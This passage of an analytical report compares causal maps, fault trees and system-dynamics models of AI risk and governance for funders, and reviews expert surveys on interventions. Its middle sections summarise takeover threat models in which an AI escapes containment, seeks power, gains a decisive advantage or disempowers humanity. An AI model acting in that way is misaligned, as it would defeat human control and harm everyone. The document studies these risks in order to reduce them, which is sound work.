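| Intent | Goals; the beliefs that goals come from; the ability to step outside any one set of beliefs | Whether governments see AI as a race |

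Meadows thought people spend nearly all their effort on the numbers, which seldom change how a system behaves. A number matters when it sets off something higher on the list, as b does in the model above when it rises past a. She would have ranked delays higher if people could change them more easily. She advised slowing growth instead so that the response can keep up, and the effect of halving a is consistent with that advice.

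Meadows's ranking is a practitioner's rule of thumb. Murphy (2022), in *Leverage Is Fractal, Relative… And What Else?*, points out that Meadows supported it only with her own experience and feedback from colleagues, and that nobody had properly tested it in the 25 years since, despite thousands of citations. Meadows herself called it a work in progress. The top entries are also hard to act on, because a funder who learns that beliefs matter most still doesn't know how to change them.

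Murphy's other objection is that leverage depends on who is acting. The rules may be a powerful place to intervene, but a policymaker can change them far more easily than a student activist can. A universal ranking doesn't account for how far each actor can move a lever. An activist might do better to choose a lower-ranked intervention within reach, or to look for leverage over the policymaker.

There is some evidence against targeting only the highest-ranked leverage points. *Enhancing the transformative potential of sustainability innovations* found that most of the innovations it classed as transformative combined deep leverage points with shallow ones. Projects that worked mainly on values and awareness, with few concrete results, had limited potential. The study covered sustainability projects, so it is weak evidence about AI, but it suggests that leverage points work better together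 than the ranking implies.

Writers on AI sometimes use the terms of system dynamics without building a model. In *Decoding the Black Box*, Tallam (2025) names transparent data practices, wider consultation and routine audits as leverage points for AI governance, and says they could bring significant improvements with little disruption. All three are plausible, but Tallam gives no stocks, flows or estimates, so readers cannot tell how much an audit, for example, would change the outcome.

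### Sensitivity and loop dominance

With a working simulation, a modeller can measure leverage inside the model, most simply by one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis, as with causal networks. In the capacity model, raising b by 1% lowers the final capacity by about 1% when b/a is 2, but by about 9% when b/a is 1.1. A lever's strength therefore depends on the state of the system at the time, and a ranking based on a single starting point can mislead.

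A more thorough method varies all the uncertain parameters at once. *Dynamical models of AI governability*, from the nonprofit AI lab EleutherAI, draws them at random from wide ranges and runs the model many times. EleutherAI warns against reading any one simulated path as the likely future, and instead uses the model to find which uncertainties could reverse the prediction and which interventions might have a large effect.

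Sometimes nobody can estimate the decisive parameter in time. For example, suppose two versions of the capacity model both have a = 0.5, but b is 0.45 in the first and 0.55 in the second. After three years, capacity is 2.6 in the first and 2.4 in the second, a difference smaller than the noise in any real measure of AI progress. Yet the first version grows without limit, while the second levels off at 11.

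Other methods look for the feedback loop that drives the system's behaviour, because weakening or strengthening that loop may be the best way to change the behaviour. *Eigenvalue Analysis of Dominant Feedback Loops* (Nathan Forrester, 1983) proposed doing this with eigenvalues, which describe how fast each pattern of behaviour in a model grows, fades or oscillates. The analyst raises the strength of one loop by 1% and calculates the percentage change in each eigenvalue.

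The gap in the capacity model has one eigenvalue, a − b, which is −0.5 when a = 0.5 and b = 1. Raising b by 1% changes it to −0.51, so the gap closes 2% faster. Raising a by 1% changes it to −0.495, so the gap closes 1% more slowly. By this measure the limiter has twice as much influence as the growth loop.

Real models are harder to analyse. Kampmann and Oliva (2006), in *Loop eigenvalue elasticity analysis*, tried the method on three models and concluded that its usefulness depends on the kind of model. The method also needs smooth equations. Schoenberg, Davidsen and Eberlein (2019), in *Understanding model behavior using loops that matter*, report that Oliva had to remove a stock and rewrite some equations to analyse a model of service quality, and that these changes altered the simulation's results. AI policy has many sudden thresholds, so a model of it would have the same problem.

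An alternative called the pathway participation metric identifies the causal path that contributes most to changes in a single stock. It handles sudden jumps, but critics say it explains oscillations poorly and can miss one of two paths of similar importance.

Schoenberg and colleagues instead score each link by how much it contributed to a change that happened in the simulation. Suppose race pressure rises by 4 points in a month, and a rival's new model would have raised it by 3 points if nothing else had changed. The link from the rival's model to race pressure then scores 3/4. A loop's score is the product of the scores of its links. A loop or group of loops is dominant if it accounts for at least half of the change across all the stocks in a given period. The calculation uses only numbers that the simulation already produces, so the equations don't have to be smooth.

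A dominant loop is not always the best place to intervene. A loop scores zero while any variable in it stays constant. If a government had the power to halt training but had never used it, the loop through that power would score zero, even though using it might greatly change the system's behaviour. The scores explain the system's current behaviour, so a modeller still has to test policies that nobody has used yet. Any leverage point found in these ways is also only as reliable as the model, as Schoenberg and colleagues note about the eigenvalue method.

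### The testing rule with a feedback loop

The compulsory testing example from the discussion of causal networks shows how leaving out a feedback loop can reverse a recommendation. In that example, half of all developers were under high race pressure, and making everyone test lowered the probability of harm from 0.175 to 0.15. That calculation held race pressure constant.

But compulsory testing could itself raise race pressure. If it delays every release by a few months, rivals outside the rule's reach get closer, and developers may rush the rest of their work to make up the time. When everyone tests, the probability of harm is 0.05 under low pressure and 0.25 under high pressure. If *p* is the share of developers under high pressure, the overall probability is

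0.05 × (1 − p) + 0.25 × p = 0.05 + 0.20p

This exceeds the baseline of 0.175 whenever p is above 0.625. If the rule raised p to 0.65, the probability of harm would be 0.18, and developers would cause more harm with the rule than without it.

A stock-and-flow version also shows when this would happen. Let the stock be the share of developers under high pressure. Suppose that once the rule is in force, 6.5% of the low-pressure developers move to high pressure each month, and 3.5% of the high-pressure developers move the other way. The share then rises gradually from 50% towards 65%:

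| Months after the rule starts | Share under high pressure | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.150 |
| 6 | 57% | 0.164 |
| 12 | 61% | 0.172 |
| 18 | 63% | 0.175 (just above the baseline) |
| Long run | 65% | 0.180 |

A government that evaluated the rule after one year would find less harm than before and might declare it a success, but the benefit would be gone six months later.

The error here comes from leaving out the loop, which can happen with either method. A Bayesian network with an added arrow from the testing rule to race pressure would also give 0.18, and a system dynamics model without the loop would also support the rule. The approaches differ mainly in the habits of the people who use them. People trained in system dynamics look for responses that feed back on the original problem, while people trained in causal inference look for confounders.

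The loop could also work the other way. If a rule that covered every serious competitor made developers less afraid of losing their place, race pressure would fall and testing would do more good than the original calculation suggests. Neither method can determine whether the rule would raise or lower race pressure, because that depends on how developers respond, which has to be observed.

### What each approach needs and where it fails

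| | Bayesian network | System dynamics model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Probabilities for each combination of direct causes | Starting stocks, a formula for each flow, and delays |
| Time and loops | Need a copy of each variable for every time step | Part of every model |
| Uncertainty | A probability for each outcome | Usually one path per run, so ranges need many runs |
| Tests against data | Missing arrows imply that some variables are unrelated once others are known | The simulated path should match past records |
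| Typical errors | Omitting a common cause or a response | Choosing the wrong formula, or averaging away rare events |

Neither set of inputs is easy to get for AI. Experts can at least estimate how likely serious harm is if a rushed developer skips testing, but it is harder for them to say how many units of restraint one unit of public alarm produces each year. But system dynamics can use time series that a static network does not use, such as records of chip deliveries or of the time between an incident and a new rule.

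Confounding can still bias a model written as equations. Suppose new regulation has tended to follow AI incidents, and a modeller estimates b from that pattern. If wider use of AI caused both the incidents and the demand for regulation, the model would exaggerate how strongly governments respond to incidents. Causal networks have explicit rules for spotting this mistake, such as the back-door criterion. Causal loop diagrams have no equivalent rules, and Crielaard and colleagues stress that they mainly record what their makers believe.

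Matching past data is a weak test of a model, because a model with a dozen adjustable parameters can often reproduce a few years of data even if its causal structure is wrong. The two capacity models with b = 0.45 and b = 0.55 would both pass. Checking a causal network's predictions about which variables should be unrelated can be a stricter test, but it requires many comparable cases, and only a handful of companies develop frontier AI.

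System dynamics also tends to turn events into averages. WillPetillo and colleagues acknowledge that they replaced unpredictable headline incidents with a steady incident rate. This can greatly change a model's results. If a legislature acts only after a disaster, and there is a 10% chance of one each year, there is a 65% chance that it will act within ten years. In a model with a steady flow of a tenth of a disaster a year, it may never act.

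#### Guesses that look precise

Critics have long objected that simulations make guesses look like knowledge. Giving "public concern" a value of 0.4 and drawing a smooth curve to 2035 suggests that someone has measured public concern. Readers may remember the curve and forget how the modellers chose the value.

WillPetillo and colleagues reply that building their model had the opposite effect on them. Assumptions that had seemed harmless became uncomfortable once they had to calculate with them, and their list of known unknowns grew. They regard the diagram as the main product and use the simulation to check it. When the output looks implausible, they look for the faulty assumption.

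This is a good defence of building models, but it does less to justify showing the results to other people, who see the curves without having gone through the discomfort. Also, if modellers revise a model until its output looks plausible to them, the output can no longer serve as independent evidence that their intuitions are right. They are also most likely to remove surprising results, which might be the most useful thing a model of AI could produce. The team had not yet systematically varied the parameters to see which conclusions would hold, and describes this as the natural next step.

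Bayesian networks are open to the same criticism, since a probability of 0.25 can be as much of a guess as a growth rate of 0.5. With either method, a conclusion deserves more trust if it holds across the whole range of reasonable guesses. For example, the conclusion that a stronger response can backfire when it is late deserves more trust than the conclusion that capacity will level off at 2, because only the first holds for many values of a and b.

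#### Combining the two

The monthly model of race pressure belongs to both traditions. If "the share of developers under high pressure" is read as "the probability that a developer is under high pressure", the model becomes a dynamic Bayesian network, which is a network unrolled over time. It gives a probability for every outcome, and a modeller can update those probabilities when, for example, a developer cancels a planned round of tests.

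The network's size is still the difficulty. If a modeller divides three stocks into ten levels each, and lets each stock depend on the previous month's levels of all three, the network needs 27,000 probabilities (nine per stock for each of 1,000 combinations). A system dynamics model of the same stocks might need ten or twenty numbers.

A combination that takes less work keeps the equations and gives each uncertain parameter a probability distribution, as EleutherAI does. The modeller can also make incidents occur at random in each run, which restores the distinction between a rare disaster and frequent small incidents. The runs produce a range of outcomes for each policy, and a funder can check how often one policy beats another across them. Each policy should be tested with the same random draws to keep the comparison fair.

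## The causal maps of AI risk that exist and what they leave out

Since at least 2016, researchers have drawn maps of how AI might lead to catastrophe. Some are fault trees, some are diagrams of a debate, and a language model wrote one of them. A funder looking for intervention points on a map needs to know what its nodes stand for, and whether an arrow means that one thing causes another or only that one claim supports another. It also matters whether the map includes numbers and whether anyone can influence the things its nodes stand for.

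### A fault tree for superintelligence

A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and breaks it into the combinations of conditions that would produce it. Engineers have long used fault trees to study the safety of nuclear power plants. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents one for AI, called ASI-PATH. Its unwanted event is a global catastrophe caused by an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects.

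The tree covers one kind of story. People build a "seed AI" that can improve itself, the improvements compound in a "takeoff", and the resulting ASI becomes powerful enough to dominate the world and uses that power to cause a catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold for this to happen:

| Condition | Interventions linked to it |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence from a takeoff is possible | None |
| Somebody creates a seed AI | Review boards |
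| Containment fails | Review boards, human enhancement, AI confinement, AI enforcement |
| Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail | Encouraging safety research |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | None |
| Nothing deters the ASI from acting unsafely | None |

The five classes of intervention differ a lot in how ready they are to use. Review boards would judge how risky research projects are and could block them, redirect their funding or set rules for publication. They might miss secret projects, and a board in one country may have no authority over projects in another. People can start encouraging safety research without any new institution, including by funding it and cultivating norms of responsibility among researchers.

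The other three are more speculative. Human enhancement would use technology such as brain-computer interfaces to help people keep up with AI, but it may arrive too late. Confinement means building restrictions into the AI, such as a design that only lets it answer questions. Enforcement means using AIs to stop other AIs from gaining a dominant position.

Three of the six conditions have no intervention linked to them. Barrett and Baum say their selection is only illustrative, but the gaps would be hard to fill. Whether a takeoff is possible depends mostly on facts that nobody can change, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that nothing could deter an ASI that already had a decisive advantage.

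#### Why blocking one condition would be enough

The six conditions meet at an AND gate, which means that the catastrophe happens only if all of them hold. If C₁ to C₆ are the conditions, then

P(catastrophe) = P(C₁ and C₂ and … and C₆) ≤ the smallest of P(C₁), …, P(C₆)

Making any one condition impossible therefore makes this kind of catastrophe impossible. If review boards could cut the probability of a seed AI to 1%, the probability of such a catastrophe could not exceed 1%, however likely the other conditions were. This is true even if the conditions depend on each other.

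But few real interventions block a condition almost completely, and dependence matters a great deal for partial ones. Barrett and Baum give an example. An early seed AI would run on weaker hardware, so its takeoff might be slower and easier to contain, but people would have had less time to learn how to give it safe goals. Here are some invented numbers for the two conditions involved:

| | Early seed AI | Late seed AI |
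|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Attempts to make goals safe fail | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Both fail | 0.36 | 0.40 |

A delay would raise the joint probability from 0.36 to 0.40, because it helps with goals but also makes containment harder. An analyst who treated the conditions as independent would expect the delay to cut the probability to 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20.

Lower down, the tree has many OR gates, which make a condition much harder to block. A seed AI could be a system with general human-level intelligence, a specialist in AI research that is weak at most other things, a partial or complete emulation of a human brain, or something else. Brain emulation needs three steps (scanning a brain, translating the scan into a digital model and running it), so stopping any one of them would block that route but leave the others open. Of the listed systems, the specialist most resembles today's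 research agents.

#### When nobody knows which gate to draw

Barrett and Baum list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI, including safe goals and goals that stay stable as the AI changes. They did not know whether any one of the four would be enough or all four would be necessary, so they drew a gate labelled "AND/OR?".

The choice of gate can matter more than the probabilities. Suppose each of the four measures independently has a 50% chance of failing. If any one measure is enough, goal safety fails only when all four fail, a chance of about 6%. If all four are necessary, the chance of failure is about 94%. A funder would probably concentrate on the most promising measure in the first case but would have to support all four in the second.

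A similar problem affects containment. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on takeoff fail *or* if the measures around the finished ASI fail. They then restate this as the AI taking off *and* nothing containing the resulting ASI. Only the second version fits their definition of containment, and under it society needs just one of the two safeguards to work, rather than both.

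ASI-PATH has no probabilities. Barrett and Baum thought rigorous numbers would take much more research, which they left to future work. The tree therefore shows which combinations would be sufficient for catastrophe, but it cannot rank the five interventions.

### Maps of a debate

*Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019) maps what researchers disagreed about. Most of its nodes are questions, such as whether the first human-level AI will behave like a single agent pursuing goals, or whether its abilities will jump suddenly. The map links the answers to the scenarios and research approaches they make more or less plausible. For example, someone who expects a goal-directed agent has more reason to want something close to a mathematical proof that it is safe, while someone who expects gradual progress and easily corrected systems can rely more on finding and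 fixing problems along the way.

The arrows stand for "flows of evidence or soft relations", and the map has no numbers. Many of the nodes are facts that people can discover but not change. Nobody can control whether today's machine learning methods will scale to human-level AI, although a funder might pay to find out. In decision analysis terms, such nodes may have value of information but no value of control.

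One reader commented that everything on the map was technical. It had no node for whether AI developers will be careful by default, which affects how far anyone can rely on fixing problems along the way. Shah was fairly optimistic that they will be, since extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. The reader pointed out that a company would suffer only a small part of the harm from extinction, so it might still take too much risk. One of the two authors agreed that this was a crux, a question whose answer would change people's conclusions.

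#### MTAIR

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) set out in 2021 to extend the Cottier and Shah map and eventually quantify it. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory funded the first year, and the team built the model in Analytica, a program for drawing and calculating decision models.

The model's layers run from inputs on the left to failures on the right. The inputs, such as hardware progress and the race to build high-level machine intelligence, feed into modules on how such AI might arrive, how quickly it would improve and whether training could produce systems with goals of their own. In one group of failures, a misaligned AI or a coalition gains a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. In the other, humanity loses control gradually or through competition, with no single winner.

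Some parts of the model are specific enough to calculate. For example, a project could gain a decisive advantage by growing until it accounts for more than half of the world economy. The model compares the time this would take with the project's lead over its rivals. If a project started with 0.1% of the world economy and grew tenfold each year while the rest stood still, it would reach half after about three years, so a two-year lead would not be enough. The team treats half the world economy as an upper limit on the advantage needed, because a project might also take power by manipulating people, or build its strength along the way, as Napoleon built his Grande Armée during his conquest of Europe.

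Other parts of the model are much less developed. For many of the safety research programmes it includes, the team was still working out how they were supposed to reduce risk, and it described its attempts to model their success as approximate. The team also thought its treatment of loss of control was too binary, partly because the model ignored the possibility of recovery.

In MTAIR's diagram, an arrow from A to B means that learning about A should change one's estimate of B, and the team warns that A need not cause B. For example, one module contains analogies between AI and human evolution, which inform the estimate of how fast AI will improve. A different view of evolution would change that estimate but not the actual rate of improvement. Anyone looking for intervention points would therefore have to separate the causal arrows from the rest before applying the do-operator.

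The team planned to collect probabilities from experts and run the model many times with values drawn from their answers, but in 2021 this was still mostly a plan. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* treats the elicitation as related but separate work and asks readers how to proceed. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the summary report, describes initial software that "can incorporate probability estimates". MTAIR therefore produced a detailed structure and a tool that could accept numbers, but it was still far from estimating what any intervention would achieve.

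### Turning written arguments into networks

Building MTAIR by hand took a large team. In the thesis *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) tries to speed up this work with language models. Meyer's system, AMTAIR, converts a text into a structured outline of its claims and how they depend on each other, then adds probabilities and turns the result into a Bayesian network. Meyer reports that this reduces weeks of manual work to minutes, but describes the extraction as imperfect and the validation as preliminary.

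Meyer's main example is an argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith that AI systems might seek power and permanently disempower humanity. Carlsmith split the argument into six premises about events before 2070 and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. The last column is a new calculation from those figures:

| Premise | Probability | Fall in the total if this probability drops by 10 points |
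|---|---|---|
| Building AI that can plan, understands its situation and outperforms people at important tasks becomes feasible | 65% | 0.8 points |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 0.6 points |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 1.3 points |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 0.8 points |
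| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% | 1.3 points |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 0.5 points |

The six probabilities multiply to about 5%, although Carlsmith later raised the overall figure to more than 10%. A network makes it easy to see how new evidence would change the result. For example, someone who thinks events have already shown the first two premises to be true would multiply only the other four, which gives about 10%.

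The table's ranking depends on how far people can change the probability of each premise, and Carlsmith's probabilities don't show this. The table assumes a cut of ten points to each, which seems to favour working on the difficulty of building safe systems or on stopping a disaster from spreading. But if the same effort cut each probability by a tenth of its value, every premise would be equally good to work on, because each cut would lower the total by a tenth.

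Carlsmith's argument is also unusually easy to convert into a network. Each premise presupposes the previous ones, so Carlsmith had to supply only six numbers. Most essays lack this structure and support only a few of the probabilities that a network needs for each combination of causes. A language model can fill in the rest, but the network would then mix the author's beliefs with the language model's guesses.

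Even a perfect extraction would reproduce only what the author believed. AMTAIR is therefore promising for comparing several people's arguments, since it could show where their numbers differ, but it provides no new evidence on whose numbers are right.

### Several roads to catastrophe

More recent maps cover more than a takeover by a superintelligence. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, drew flowcharts for six risks:

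- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- sudden loss of control
- gradual loss of control
- environmental harm
- geopolitical conflict

Each flowchart follows one scenario from a hazard to an event to a harm. The arrows are meant to show causal links, and Chin marks points where someone could reduce the risk. In the biological scenario, developers could limit what a biological design tool can do, and governments could prepare to contain an outbreak.

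Chin found that the best places to intervene differ from risk to risk. For sudden loss of control, they are mostly early, such as halting development when models get close to dangerous levels of automated research. Gradual loss of control starts with AI that is good at many jobs, which people want, so most of the remedies come later and involve managing how society uses AI and making sure displaced workers can meet their needs. Many of the risks are entirely outside developers' control. Chin concludes that intervening early in the causal chain is necessary but not sufficient.

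The flowcharts have no probabilities and do not try to cover all the ways each risk could unfold. The scenario for sudden loss of control comes from a work of fiction. Chin pairs each risk with a historical event, such as the 2010 "Flash Crash", when interacting trading algorithms helped erase almost $1 trillion of stock market value within half an hour. These cases make the mechanisms easier to believe, but they do not show how strong any causal link in the flowcharts is.

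A still newer map, in Sienicki and Sienicki's *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), extends the chain at the other end by separating human extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, and by adding failures of recovery. Severe damage from AI is only one step towards extinction, because people are widely dispersed and some might adapt. Sienicki and Sienicki want separate evidence for every arrow in a pathway, so that evidence of serious harm is not mistaken for evidence of extinction.

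They also describe a gap between what AI can do and what people can control, much like the gap between capacity and limiter in system dynamics. They say that neither side has an agreed unit of measurement, so they use the gap only as shorthand and do not estimate a probability of extinction.

The lesson of ASI-PATH that blocking one condition is enough is weaker when there are several pathways. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, blocking a necessary step reduces the risk from that pathway but not from the others. If three independent pathways each had a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe, the overall chance would be about 14%. Closing one of them completely would lower it to just under 10%.

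### Why counting arrows does not measure leverage

Longterm Wiki's *AI Risk Parameter Interaction Network Model* connects 22 "parameters", such as racing intensity, regulatory capacity and societal trust. Unlike the other maps, it ranks them by leverage. "Epistemic health", roughly how well a society can work out what is true, ranks first, followed by the quality of institutions.

Language models wrote the whole wiki, mainly Anthropic's Claude through the coding tool Claude Code. The wiki's creator calls it early and experimental and warns that any percentage or grade without a citation may well be Claude's guess. The page on the network cites no sources and describes its estimates of link strength as "order-of-magnitude guesses".

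Each parameter's rank depends on its outgoing influence minus its incoming influence. Influence is measured by counting arrows, with stronger ones given more weight. Epistemic health has an outgoing influence of 8 and an incoming influence of 3, so its net score is +5. Racing intensity scores only +1.

These scores do not match the page's own table of 14 causal links. In the table, epistemic health has one strong outgoing link (to societal trust) and one strong incoming link, so its net score should be zero however strong links are weighted. Racing intensity has two strong outgoing links and two medium incoming ones, so its score should be positive. The page's list of feedback loops implies more links, including a second one out of epistemic health, but too few to explain a score of 8.

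The method would still be flawed if the arithmetic were correct. Subtracting incoming influence makes no causal sense, because a variable does not affect other things less just because many things affect it. Incoming arrows may even be useful to a funder, since they show ways to change the variable. The score also depends on how finely the modeller divides up the variables, as Crielaard and colleagues found with centrality rankings. If the wiki split "institutional quality" into courts, regulators and legislatures, a parameter that affected all three would gain two outgoing arrows without having any more influence.

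An effect estimate would instead follow a change along a path. In the wiki's table, epistemic health reaches the "safety-capability gap", a measure of whether safety keeps up with capability, through five links:

epistemic health → societal trust → institutional quality → regulatory capacity → racing intensity → safety-capability gap

If each link passed on half of the change it received, only about 3% of a change in public reasoning would reach the gap, compared with half of a change in racing intensity, which affects the gap directly. The path from public reasoning is also slow, because the wiki gives four of its five links a delay of years. If each of those delays were two years, better public reasoning would take more than eight years to affect the gap. The halving and the two-year delays are invented, but the example shows how a parameter could rank first by arrows and have little effect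 in time to matter.

### Chips, researchers and norms

A common complaint about these maps is that they say a lot about how AI could fail and very little about the upstream variables that governments and funders can move. This is largely true, but hardware is a partial exception:

| Map | Compute | AI researchers | Norms about testing and caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Baum | Hardware that an AI could use during takeoff | No node | Review boards, as an intervention |
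| Cottier and Shah | No node | No node | No node |
| MTAIR | A module on hardware progress | No module at the top level | Laws and norms that might stop a project from gaining too much power |
| Chin | Data centres, as a source of carbon emissions | No node | Capability tests, as a general safeguard |
| Longterm Wiki | A remedy for racing, not a parameter | Only "human expertise" in general | Safety culture, with audits as a remedy |

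The maps that include compute mostly use it to forecast when powerful AI will arrive or how fast it will improve. None of the maps traces how a developer would respond to an export control on chips and how that response would affect the capability of its next model. The maps also almost entirely omit the movement of researchers between companies, countries or fields. The Longterm Wiki comes closest to covering norms, but it treats "safety culture" as one quantity and doesn't distinguish a promise to test from a test that changes a release decision.

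If these variables were added to the diagram, some would need arrows to more than one node. In ASI-PATH, chip supply would affect both the chance that somebody creates a seed AI and the amount of hardware that AI could use in a takeoff. A limit on chip production would reduce both. A pause on AI research that let chip production continue would also delay the seed AI, but chips would accumulate in the meantime, and the takeoff might be faster when it came. The two policies could therefore have opposite effects on containment, even though both would slow down AI.

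Many of the people who make these maps would reply that they were not trying to rank intervention points. Cottier and Shah wanted to help researchers identify their disagreements and discuss them more productively. MTAIR had the same aim, and Meyer wants to compare the arguments of people with different worldviews. This is a reasonable defence of a map without numbers, because two people who give different overall probabilities of catastrophe may argue for hours without finding out that they disagree only about how suddenly AI will improve. The exchange about whether developers will be careful is a small example of a map helping discussion, because a reader noticed that the diagram left out an important question and an author agreed.

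Locating a disagreement helps a funder only if resolving it would change what the funder does. Whether AI will improve suddenly or gradually matters a lot to a funder choosing between work done beforehand and monitoring systems after release. Sudden improvement would leave little chance to correct mistakes, so the earlier work would be worth more, while monitoring would be worth more if improvement were gradual. For a choice between chip controls and testing rules, however, much of the disagreement is about how developers and their rivals would respond, and the existing maps have few nodes for recording it.

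## What experts say when asked which interventions matter

For most links in a causal map of AI development, the only available numbers come from people's judgements, so several groups have surveyed experts. The surveys' rankings conflict in places, most sharply over compulsory audits, probably in part because their questions differed.

### How 272 experts rated the AI race

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these surveys, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 kinds of AI risk. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and see each other's answers in between. The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025 and could add reasons. In October and November they saw everyone's answers and reasons from the previous round and could revise their own ratings. The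 form already contained their earlier answers, which saved time but may have discouraged revisions. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds.

Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantive publications on AI governance and risk. The researchers invited 826 people from their own database and from participants' suggestions, and 163 of them (20%) took part. Others nominated themselves through a public form or came through professional networks. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and 68 of them rated "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for advantage and so release unsafe systems.

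For each risk, the experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to things like democracy. They did this once for "business as usual" and once for a world of "pragmatic mitigations". The last column below is a new calculation from their averages:

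| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Proportional fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

Competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity, and of these four risks it fell by the largest proportion. Saeri and colleagues say large falls could mean that experts find a risk easier to reduce, that mitigations are already under way, or that a high number has more room to fall. The last explanation fits competitive dynamics poorly, because it started lower than dangerous capabilities and fell about as many points. But a partly different set of people rated each risk, so the difference between the two may also reflect who answered.

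A bigger problem is that nobody knows which policies the experts had in mind. The survey described the second scenario in one sentence, as a world where organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address AI risks. The researchers kept the description short because they worried that a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would steer the answers. One respondent suggested that developers could form a jointly owned insurance company and police each other through it, with some nudging from governments. Another may have imagined a treaty. The 7% averages over all these packages, so it doesn't estimate the effect of any one of them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked which mitigations would work.

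The risks also cause each other. One expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of causing catastrophe because it leads to racing and unsafe deployment. Another changed their ratings after deciding that severe harms often trace back to competition. In a causal graph, governance failure would be upstream of racing, and racing upstream of dangerous capabilities, so an expert could count a single imagined disaster towards all three. A high score for an upstream risk may therefore reflect only how far back the expert traced the harm.

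Experts in the study also assigned the most responsibility for addressing AI risks to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and comparatively little to the infrastructure companies that supply compute and data. These ratings seem to be limited evidence about compute as a lever, because the survey's definition of responsibility combined obligation, capability and causal influence in a single rating. An expert could believe that cloud providers have a great deal of power over AI development and still give them a low score because they don't think stopping disasters is the providers' job.

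### Would it work, would it pass, and would more effort help?

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) asked experts how effective 27 specific measures would be against four large-scale risks, such as the disruption of critical infrastructure. Of the 303 experts invited, 76 (25%) replied. The three measures they rated highest were reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, pre-deployment audits by outsiders, and pre-deployment risk assessments. For each of the three, more than 60% of respondents agreed that it would be effective against every one of the four risks.

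Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, found almost the opposite about audits. In their study for RAND, a nonprofit research institute, 24 US-based experts rated 11 categories of law and policy for desirability and feasibility over three Delphi rounds in January and February 2025. Mandatory audits were among the least promising, along with mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors. Voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks did best.

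Both results could be right. The 2024 survey told respondents to assume that the law required each measure and that companies carried it out well. It did ask about technical feasibility, but a measure can be technically easy and still have no chance of passing Congress. RAND's experts had to consider whether anyone would adopt a measure. The panels also differed, so the wording of the questions may not explain the whole disagreement.

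The 2024 survey's instruction to assume good execution also matters, because it excludes offsetting responses from the answers. A respondent who followed it would have ignored the possibility that compulsory tests become a formality.

For a funder, there is a further question, which is whether more effort would change anything. Here are three measures with invented numbers:

| Measure | Reduction in probability of harm if adopted | Chance of adoption now | Chance with the funder's money |
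|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory audits | 10 points | 10% | 12% |
| Voluntary standards | 3 points | 80% | 82% |
| Legal protection for outside researchers | 2 points | 40% | 60% |

Audits would do the most good if adopted. Weighted by the chance of adoption, voluntary standards have the largest expected reduction, at 2.4 points, compared with 1.0 for audits and 0.8 for legal protection. But funding helps only by raising the chance of adoption. It would add an expected reduction of 0.4 points for legal protection, 0.2 for audits and 0.06 for voluntary standards, which would probably go ahead anyway.

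Suppose a survey asks 100 experts to name the "most promising" measure. Half take this to mean the most effective one and vote for audits. The other half multiply effectiveness by the chance of adoption and vote for voluntary standards. Nobody votes for the most cost-effective measure.

Asking directly about extra effort doesn't entirely solve this problem. If a survey asks whether each field should get more or fewer resources, respondents who assume a growing budget can answer "more" every time, while those who assume a fixed budget have to answer "fewer" for at least one field if they answer "more" for another. Their answers would look like a disagreement about priorities even if they ranked the fields identically.

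Some surveys don't require experts to choose between interventions. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reports the answers of 51 experts, out of 92 invited, to 50 statements about what companies trying to build human-level AI should do. On average, they agreed with every statement, and 98% agreed that the companies should have third parties audit their models. These results are useful to a regulator who wants to know what informed people consider reasonable, but much less useful to someone who can work on only two of the 50 practices.

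Feasibility ratings can also go out of date quickly. RAND's experts thought comprehensive federal measures against catastrophic AI risks were unlikely within five to ten years. About sixteen months later, the Trump administration issued its directive on two Anthropic models. The forecast may still prove right, since a single directive is not comprehensive regulation, but the panel might well rate government restrictions differently today.

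### Whether to poll people about intermediate goals

In an earlier survey commissioned by Open Philanthropy, the think tank Rethink Priorities tried to address the lack of agreement on goals that Muehlhauser had described. For the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, the team contacted 229 people in October and November 2022 who it had reason to believe were knowledgeable about AI governance aimed at protecting the long-term future. It received 107 responses (47%).

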